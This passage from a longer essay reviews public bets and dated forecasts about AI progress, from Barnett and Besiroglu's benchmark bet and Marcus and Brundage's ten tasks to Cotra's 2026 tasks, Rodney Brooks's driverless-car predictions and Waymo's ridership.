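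The robot and car conditions also depended on what companies published. A robot maker had to report a failure rate below 1% in a natural setting, with enough detail to work out the robot's speed. No well-known demonstration has included these figures. Tesla had to publish an error rate that included mistakes a human driver stepped in to prevent, which its crash statistics leave out. One reader asked to widen the condition to any self-driving service, since the advance might come from another company, but the bet remained limited to Tesla.

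### The concessions

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. None of the seven events had strictly occurred when Barnett conceded, and he had told readers that GPT-4's average did not settle the MMLU condition. But he expected to lose, thought a win would probably rest on a technicality, and did not want to face years of people declaring victory early.

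Besides betting $500 at even odds on the 2026 deadline, they staked $500 against $1,500 on the same list for 2030. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. He was therefore less confident than the offer suggested. The offer was also a poor test of the post it answered, as several readers complained, because someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no obvious reason to accept even odds.

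By the summer of 2022, Barnett had already lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50%. When he made the offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. Within three months, Google's Minerva model had passed 50%. Barnett then downloaded the dataset for the first time and found that many of the problems only required putting numbers into a known formula. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of hard competition problems, and on the few examples they quoted. He also learned that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the low score reflected a weak model as much as a hard test.

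Before conceding, he went through the whole list and found fault with almost all of it. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and he would lose on the training condition if that continued for another three and a half years (a factor of 128). On APPS, wrong programs could pass all the test cases. He had also taken Christiano's word for how hard an Olympiad gold was. He was "quite shocked" not to have noticed these weaknesses earlier.

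Barnett still thought he was right about the robot, but no longer about the car. He wrote that self-driving technology was already quite good and that 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. This was too optimistic, at least on the terms of the bet, because the Tesla condition had not been met by the deadline. He was right about the rest of the list. In February 2025, the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put the pair's chance at 8%. Barnett had commented there that he would lose unless something strange happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks, which is close to what happened with APPS.

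### What an observer could have learned in 2023

The text-based items were informative well before anyone met a threshold, because they came with scores. A jump from 6.9% to 50% on MATH shows substantial progress even if the target is 90%. Robot makers were not publishing comparable failure rates for dish-washing. An observer in 2023 could therefore see that AI was moving quickly towards the text-based targets, but had little way of telling how far it was from the others.

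Someone who followed the scores would have rightly expected large gains in mathematics and programming over the next three years, while the robot and the car gave good reason not to expect a robot in every kitchen by 2026. It would have been a mistake, though, to treat the physical items as a measure of AI in general. Barnett came close to this in April 2022, when he wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems. One reader answered that an AI could take over every country on earth without being able to wash a dish. The writer who had issued the original warning, and had by then retracted it, argued that driving and handling objects need excellent models of the visual world and solutions to control problems, neither of which has much to do with the skill at software engineering that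 might make AI dangerous.

Few readers foresaw that only some of the seven events would happen. One reader who worked with robots expected none of them by 2026, and was right about the dish-washing robot but wrong about the MATH benchmark and the Olympiad. Another expected all seven by 2024.

The scores were much less helpful for predicting when AI would change the economy. After GPT-4, Barnett said that his median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The 2047 date comes from *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), where he defined the change as world output growing by more than 30% in a year. Nothing like that has happened so far. AI also passed 90% on MATH two years before its 2026 results on paid freelance projects.

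### Early warning or bad choice of tests?

In 2022, Barnett attributed the result to MATH being easy rather than to language models being surprisingly good at mathematics. Others drew a more worrying lesson from it. One argued that if better prompts and cleaner data could bring out so much ability, existing models must have had it all along.

Later events favour the second view. AI won Olympiad gold within a year of passing the MATH threshold, and in 2026 it settled problems that had been open for decades. If AI had passed the threshold only because MATH was easy, harder mathematics should have stayed out of reach for a long time. Barnett was right about the problems in the dataset but concluded too little from the result.

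The case that he chose badly is stronger if the items were meant to show that AGI was near. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) recounts that reasoning models improved greatly at mathematics and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told its author that this had made them expect AGI later, because skill at checkable tasks had not spread to other tasks as some had hoped. The article adds that by January 2026 many people thought this was changing as AI agents improved.

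Barnett never claimed that the benchmarks measured economic change. He chose them as fairly neutral markers that people could agree on even if they disagreed about what AI would do to the economy. They were not entirely neutral. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But the bet was meant to test whether AI was advancing as fast as the alarmed post suggested, and the benchmarks were good early evidence of its speed, though they were poor thresholds for AGI.

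Christiano wrote in advance that an Olympiad gold might raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would take the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2, which is substantial evidence but far from enough to settle the question.

### Seven items, far fewer observations

The seven events were never seven independent tests. Suppose each had a 25% chance of occurring by the deadline. If they were independent, the chance of at least two would be

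$$1 - 0.75^7 - 7 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^6 \approx 0.56,$$

and Barnett and Besiroglu should have refused their own bet. If all seven stood or fell together, the chance would be only 25% and the bet would be a good one. The truth lies somewhere between, since the same language models drove progress on MMLU, MATH, APPS and the Olympiad. For comparing text with physical work, those four results are closer to one observation than to four, and there are only two physical items to set against them.

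The thresholds also differed in how much failure they allowed. An AI could miss almost one question in five on MMLU, or one in ten on MATH, and still pass. The robot had to succeed more than 99 times in 100, and the car had to average less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the higher reliability required for the physical tasks rather than from their being physical.

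## Gary Marcus's task lists

Most of the conditions in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet were numbers, so anyone could check them against published scores. A few weeks later, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet with conditions described in words. Marcus has since agreed on a longer list, which commentators now use to test claims that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra model. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) compared that claim with Marcus's tasks. The economist Basil Halperin said that by that standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

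### The five tasks of 2022

Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to do these things:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
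- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

He adapted the list from one he had written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. The film task goes back to a 2014 article in The New Yorker, and the kitchen task extends a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

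Marcus gave Musk several reasons to doubt that AGI would come by 2029. One was that AI learns from huge numbers of everyday examples, so it handles everyday situations but fails in rare ones. A few weeks earlier, for example, a Tesla had driven itself into a parked $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus thought a household robot would need far more general intelligence than a self-driving car, because roads are similar from town to town, but every home is different and has its own dangers. This is why his cooking task specifies an arbitrary kitchen.

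His other main reason was breadth. The mind has many parts that work in different ways, so doing one or two of the tasks would not have shown that an AI was general. He therefore set the bar at three of the five. He also doubted that anyone had a good method for building systems with so many parts, since fixing one fault often creates another. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that other experts had raised the stake fivefold within days and that Musk had not replied.

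Marcus listed the five tasks roughly from easiest to hardest for people, which makes the list a small test of Moravec's paradox. AI is now closest to completing the last task, the proofs, but no robot can yet do the third, which is to cook competently in a kitchen it has never seen.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered him another bet, for $1 million, and listed fourteen things people can do that he doubted AI would do by then. Seven were physical, including cleaning unfamiliar houses, babysitting and riding a mountain bike along forest trails.

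On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed on a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, who was much more optimistic about AI progress and had left OpenAI that October after six years. They excluded physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That left four tasks from Marcus's 2022 list and seven from his 2024 list. The film task was on both lists, so it counts once.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the bet decides who picks the charities. A panel of judges acceptable to both will rule, and it can take months and consult anyone it likes.

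The judges decide what AI could do at a modest cost, which the bet puts at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI therefore doesn't fail a task just because nobody expected to profit from trying it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

At these odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, about 91%, to break even. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five 2022 tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because the older list allows two more years and none of its tasks requires AI to produce a masterpiece.

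Brundage's main problem is that three of the ten tasks require books, screenplays and scientific discoveries good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel. He can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of these three. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he needs all of the other eight. Even if each of those had an independent 90% chance of success, he would get all eight only 43% of the time.

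Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair point about definitions, since very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book. Marcus originally put those three tasks on a list meant to answer Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human. The bet mixes them with things ordinary adults do, and both men agreed only that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

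### Where the ten tasks stand

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. That fits his earlier forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. But the strongest evidence on two of the tasks is from after 3 September, and his count of zero now looks too low.

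| Task | Status in December 2026 | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Arguable | No standard test of the whole task |
| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Arguable | How many errors "reliably" allows |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing anything | Arguable | Quality, and access to sources |
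| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable | Whether success on small puzzle games carries over |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Arguable | Reliability without a lawyer's check |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Not done as worded | "Bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Not done | Taste |
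| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not done | Taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Arguable since autumn 2026 | Human help, and whether mathematics counts |
| Convert proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably done | Nobody has published the exact test |

The evidence is strongest for the proofs. About a week after Marcus's post, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) described how OpenAI had used Astra to formalise and verify a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

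The test in the bet is easier than this in one way. After another mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns about the original task, the parties limited it to 20 papers that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries. (Litt conceded a bet of his own about AI's mathematical ability in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.) The test is harder in another way, because other people wrote the papers, often leaving steps to the reader, and the AI has to get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time.

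It is debatable whether the same results complete the discovery task. The Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and its proof was not routine. However, the task requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpoge shares the credit. The Navier–Stokes solution, found by an internal OpenAI model, may be the better candidate. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and whether a proof of something most mathematicians already believed can shift a paradigm.

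The evidence on video games is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Marcus found this impressive but said nobody knew how robust the ability was. Two months earlier, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable took about 50 hours to finish Pokémon FireRed, a children's game that many websites explain in detail.

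Reading is easier to test than Marcus's wording suggests. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues had people read 67 recently published works of fiction and write pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, got both statements right in 56% of the pairs, while human readers did so in about 97%. Today's best models are far stronger and can take in a whole novel at once, so they may well pass. Films are harder because the system has to follow pictures, speech and timing together for two hours.

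Obituaries and legal briefs must not contain invented facts. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and courts have seen hundreds of similar filings since. These filings show how carelessly people use chatbots more than what AI can do at its best. With $1 million and ten person-weeks, a team could have a system look up every case it cites in a legal database. Obituaries are also difficult because newspapers often rely on interviews with relatives and colleagues, and an AI that works only from published sources may not have enough material.

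If every arguable task went Brundage's way, he would have seven, one short of winning, with about a year left.

### Taste and wording

No fixed rule can settle whether a book is of Pulitzer calibre. Even the real prizes are a poor guide, since juries disagree and most excellent books win nothing. Screenplays are harder to judge, because the Oscars honour scripts that have been filmed, while anyone judging this task would probably have to read an unproduced one. Judges could mix AI scripts with prize-winning human ones and ask experts to rate them blind, but the experts may recognise the winners, and the result would depend on which experts were asked. No AI-written book or screenplay yet has a serious claim to either standard, so for now it is easy to judge the task not done. That would be much harder if an AI wrote a novel that half the critics loved.

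The other difficult words are "reliably" and "arbitrary", which allow far less failure than the benchmark thresholds in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. In Marcus's film task, the summary must not include anything that did not happen, and the original proof task covered any proof in the literature, so a single failure disqualifies an attempt. Marcus words the tasks this way deliberately. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argues that progress on benchmarks was never enough to establish reliability or real generalisation.

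Taken literally, though, some of the tasks are beyond people too. Suppose a very careful programming team leaves one bug in every 2,000 lines. A 10,000-line program would then have five bugs on average, and if they occur at random, the chance that it has none is

$$e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%.$$

No such team could reliably write bug-free programs of this length. Early in 2026, AI agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Both were far longer than 10,000 lines, and both had faults. A more sensible standard would be the one in Marcus's definition of AGI, which is reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". If the judges read "bug-free" as "no buggier than good human work", the code task becomes arguable as well, and Brundage could reach eight even if AI wrote no prize-worthy book or screenplay.

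### What each task would predict

Some of the ten tasks have little commercial value. Few people earn a living by summarising films or writing obituaries, and hardly anyone pays to have published proofs translated into Lean. Any forecasting value these tasks have comes from the abilities they require. An AI that never invents events when summarising a novel should also be much safer to use on contracts and medical records. Formalising proofs matters because it lets people trust a long AI-written argument without spending months checking it.

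AI would accomplish other tasks too late for them to serve as warnings. Companies already pay for AI that writes buggy code, because programmers and automatic tests catch many of the bugs. Anyone who waited for bug-free programs before expecting AI to change software work would have missed the change. A system that could write a Pulitzer-calibre book would presumably have been able to write advertisements and product descriptions long before, and far more people are paid to write those. The discovery task would give no advance warning of AI's ability to do science, because making important discoveries is itself a strategically relevant capability.

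The video-game task is probably the most useful of the ten for forecasting paid work, because it tests whether AI can learn an unfamiliar system in a few hours, as a new employee does. Current AI is weak at this. Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A system that could master almost any new game by itself would probably have moved the playlists without supervision. However, a company could make success at the task weaker evidence by training its model on thousands of similar games.

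The list as a whole was a poor guide to how much money would go into AI. Marcus counted no successes on it in September 2026, but Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year. Chip sales measure what companies spend on AI, not what they gain from it. In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that profits remained elusive and that many studies had found little return on investment, which he connected to the unreliability of language models. On this view, that unreliability explains both the lack of profits and the lack of successes on the list.

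The list did better against claims that AI was about to transform the whole economy. Halperin argues that such a transformation would raise real (after-inflation) interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have climbed three or four points since 2021, and he attributes some of that rise to spending on data centres. If investors believed the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who talk of growth of 5% or 10% or more, he would expect real rates near 10%. Investors may be wrong, but in September 2026 neither real rates nor results on the ten tasks suggested that such growth had begun.

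### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

All of Marcus's tasks come from a skeptic and most are open-ended, so we can't tell from them which of these facts has kept AI from clearly passing. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was also a skeptic but chose a much more conventional test, his labour economics midterm. ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100 on it, a D, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

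Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett in early 2023 that no AI would get A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett, who had taken the skeptical side of the 2022 bet, took the optimistic side of this one. The exams consist of short written answers that are scored in points, but Caplan decides how many to award.

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader gave it the same midterm. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reported a score of 73, which would have been the fourth highest in the class. Caplan first suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam. Friends who knew the field assured him that it had not, but he also tried a new exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reported that the model scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

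The bet required A's on five out of six exams, so two A's did not formally settle it. But Caplan had expected AI to lack this ability for six years, and it appeared in about three months. The result was a good early sign that AI could answer college-level questions and would therefore cause trouble for take-home exams. It was much weaker evidence about economists' jobs, which don't consist of answering exam questions.

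### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts fast AI progress, chose tasks much more like Marcus's. In January 2026 she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one, so she expected it to do about five of the ten. She scored them on 13 August, four and a half months before the deadline.

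| Area | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours of practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
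| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as or better than a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done in spirit |

Cotra concluded that AI was progressing on her tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, games were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She considered the task of writing a mathematics paper done in spirit because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, although several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself.

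Some of the ten tasks are not holistic. An Olympiad problem has a marking scheme, and anyone can see whether a player has finished Pokémon. AI had clearly done both by August, while the tasks that depended on taste or on dealing with many people were mostly unfinished. Slay the Spire 2 is an exception, since a win rate is easy to measure but AI was still far below the top players.

Cotra chose the harder tasks to be unlikely, so comparing them with Marcus's proves little. The birthday party and the mathematics paper make a fairer comparison, because Cotra, an optimist, set both on the same day. She thought the party four times as likely as the paper, but by August AI had more or less produced the paper's mathematics, and she could not find a clear case of AI organising a party. The surveyed AI researchers made a similar mistake when they expected AI to manage everyday tasks before mathematics.

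The party also shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of evidence. Cotra asked two AI models to help with the scoring. Claude Fable rated the task as probably done already but not documented, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated it as probably not done yet. Perhaps an agent could organise a party if someone paid for enough computing and setup, but few parents would. Marcus and Brundage's cost rule deals with this problem because the test is what AI could do for a given sum, whether or not anyone has tried it. A lack of reports about weddings is more informative, because people spend a lot on planners, and Cotra was sure she would have heard of the first wedding an AI planned from start to finish.

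## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and driverless taxis

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions over a much longer period than Marcus's three-year bet with Brundage or Cotra's one-year forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Brooks doubts the timetables for new technologies rather than robots in general. He used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observed that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) recalled that when he made the predictions, the press was worrying that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear.

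Brooks uses "no earlier than" a year for events he does not expect before that year, "by" a year for events he expects to have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" for events he does not expect before 2050. He colours a date green if he was right, blue if he was too optimistic, and red, for too pessimistic, if the event happened before its "no earlier than" year. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies promised. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) scored the last of the items dated before 2030, some before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open.

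### Scoring the driving predictions

The scores below draw on his updates and on independent facts, and in several places they differ from his own.

| Event | No earlier than | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Doubtful; Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in 2020 |
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Right; none exists |
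| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | Doubtful; Nuro delivered pizza in Houston in 2021 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right; Waymo reached ten markets in February 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Right; under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 (and by 2031) | First date almost certainly right; second looks too optimistic |
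| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | 2032 | Wrong on an ordinary reading |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | 2035 | Open |

The first row depends on what counts as a major city. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* dates the start of public driverless rides in Phoenix to 2020, but the early service ran in the suburbs. The Houston case depends on whether a pizza counts as a package.

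Brooks marked the 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early. He will probably be right, but it was too soon to say so. He expected Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo grew faster than he expected in 2026, and by November it was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Another tripling would still leave it at 45, but Brooks's wording counts cities, and one metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest. Waymo's Phoenix service also reaches Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale.

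Brooks did well at predicting how fast driverless taxis would spread, but less well at predicting when the first working service would appear. He made his list because he thought adoption is slower than people expect, and this idea helped him more with the first question than the second.

### Does Waymo count?

The 2032 prediction is the most important test because it describes roughly what an ordinary taxi does. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* (2025) reports that Waymo covered 55 square miles there and 315 around Phoenix by January 2025. Brooks conceded that month that the service "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years ahead of his date, but he has not coloured the date red.

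Brooks's main objection, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), is that people help the cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give instructions to a car that is having trouble (for example, to turn left instead of right), and gig workers earn about $20 a job for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks argues that the promise in 2018 was a car that needed no human input once it had a destination. Paying remote staff also reduces the savings from having no driver.

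A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed this dependence. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service.

Waymo replies that its staff give advice and do not drive. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Senator Ed Markey that its staff had never driven its cars remotely. It said some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. A report from Senator Markey's office (2026) also describes the automated system as responsible for driving. But the companies refused to tell him how often their cars ask for help.

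Waymo has published enough to put a rough limit on it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures for February: about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, 3,000 cars, and more than 4 million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles}}{70 \times 168 \text{ hours}} \approx 340 \text{ miles per agent-hour.}$$

Brooks says people believe the cars request help every few miles. If they did so every three miles, each agent would get a request about every 32 seconds. Agents could keep up only if nearly all of these took a few seconds, so either the cars request help less often or most of the help is trivial. Either way, the company needs far less labour than a taxi firm with a driver in every car.

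The better objection is about the word "arbitrary". Waymo chooses the exact spot where it picks Brooks up, and it rarely drops him at his door. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) describes a ride in August that ended somewhere else even after he had spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support. A strict judge could rule on these grounds that the prediction has not failed. But the prediction allowed the service to be limited to a restricted area, and the drop-off is often only a short walk from the destination.

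Brooks has also been inconsistent about remote helpers. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote staff toward the 50-city prediction, though this didn't change the result. If the same rule applied to the 2032 prediction, only the dispute about drop-off points would remain. For forecasting paid work, the relevant facts are that passengers buy the rides and nobody sits in the driver's seat. By that standard, he was more than seven years too pessimistic.

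### What "no earlier than" leaves out

The severity of this miss is hard to judge because Brooks never said how confident he was. If he made ten independent predictions of this kind and thought each event had a 10% chance of happening early, he should have expected one miss. If he meant 1%, the chance of any miss would be under 10%, and the miss would suggest overconfidence.

The format also doesn't show what he expected after the date. One forecaster might think a delivery robot has a 5% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 90% chance by 2032. Another might agree about 2028 but give it only a 20% chance by 2050. Both could write "no earlier than 2028", and both would be counted as correct if the robot hadn't arrived before then.

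"No earlier than" predictions can fail only if progress is fast. Brooks now calls his predictions about people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them in 2032 and 2036 as "not wrong". Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an even better record but tell readers less. Adding a "by" date helps because the prediction can then also fail if progress is slow. Brooks gave only a few items both dates, including robot hands with human-like dexterity, which he expects no earlier than 2030 but hopes for by 2040.

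### Robots and software

Brooks's predictions about robots other than cars have held up well. He predicted that a robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In July 2026 he knew of no demonstration that worked repeatedly for even one of those tasks. He also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot handling the last ten yards of a delivery, from a van to inside the front door, before 2025, and that no such system would be deployed before 2028. A carmaker and a robot company filmed a humanoid carrying a parcel up three steps in 2019, but he has seen no plausible demonstration since. Existing food delivery robots don't qualify, because one person loads them, another unloads them and a remote operator stands by.

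He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, including its clutter and steps, would not be demonstrated in a laboratory before 2026 or sold as an expensive product before 2030. Some vacuum cleaners and home robots now navigate well on one floor, but they cannot manage a step. He excludes small four-legged robots, which can climb but which he considers unsafe around children and useless for anything else in a house. Brooks thinks he was too optimistic on most of these items because he expected research money to go to elder care, and it did not.

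Several of his software predictions were about opinion. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Some writers did say that it had reached its limits, but the era was not over. His most successful software prediction was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He claims success with large language models, which became famous in 2023 and rest on a 2017 paper. His timing was excellent, but language models are a form of deep learning, as is clear from his own January 2026 account of how they work. A year before he scored the item, he had guessed that the successor would be a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He correctly predicted that something big was coming, but it did not replace deep learning as he had expected.

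The clearest software capability on his list was a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns, which he predicted would be deployed in 2025. Brooks scored himself as too optimistic, since a language model retains only the text in its current input. This looks too harsh, because OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, and millions of people talk to it without noticing repeated patterns. But ChatGPT looks up old conversations rather than learning from them, and Brooks wanted something closer to a continuing understanding of a person's life.

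Brooks judges both driverless taxis and chatbots partly by how they work inside. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know whether researchers have solved the underlying problem, but it is less useful for predicting economic effects, which depend on what customers can buy.

These items are too few to establish that he forecasts robots better than software. The larger problem is that his 2018 list had no entry for writing computer code, proving theorems or answering professional questions, so even if all his predictions had been right, they would not have covered the areas where AI has advanced most.

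### What the industry promised

Company executives were wrong in the other direction, and by more. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. He chose the sample and applies his strict definition of "driverless", so his count of zero may be harsh, but some well-known promises were also unfulfilled under a looser definition.

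| Promise | What arrived |
|---|---|
| Lyft, 2016: driverless cars will provide most of its rides within five years | People still drive the great majority |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | None; Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its Cruise service opened in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
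| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | About half a million trips a week in 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 30 cars in Austin in 2025, each with an employee on board |

Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and General Motors closed it down in December 2024. Waymo came closest to its promise, but four years after the target date it provides about 7% of the trips it planned for. In 2018, a city planner would have done much better to believe Brooks than any of these companies, but relying on Brooks alone would have left the planner unprepared for the driverless taxis carrying the public around San Francisco six years later.

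### Waymo in late 2026

Quartz reported that Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and had reached 100,000 by that August. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives 250,000 for April 2025 and 500,000 for March 2026. Weekly rides therefore rose tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months. Since then, the company has said only "more than half a million". FutureSearch (2026), an AI forecasting service, notes that weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million, so the number of rides has probably grown too. Waymo seems unlikely to reach its goal of a million rides a week by the end of the year.

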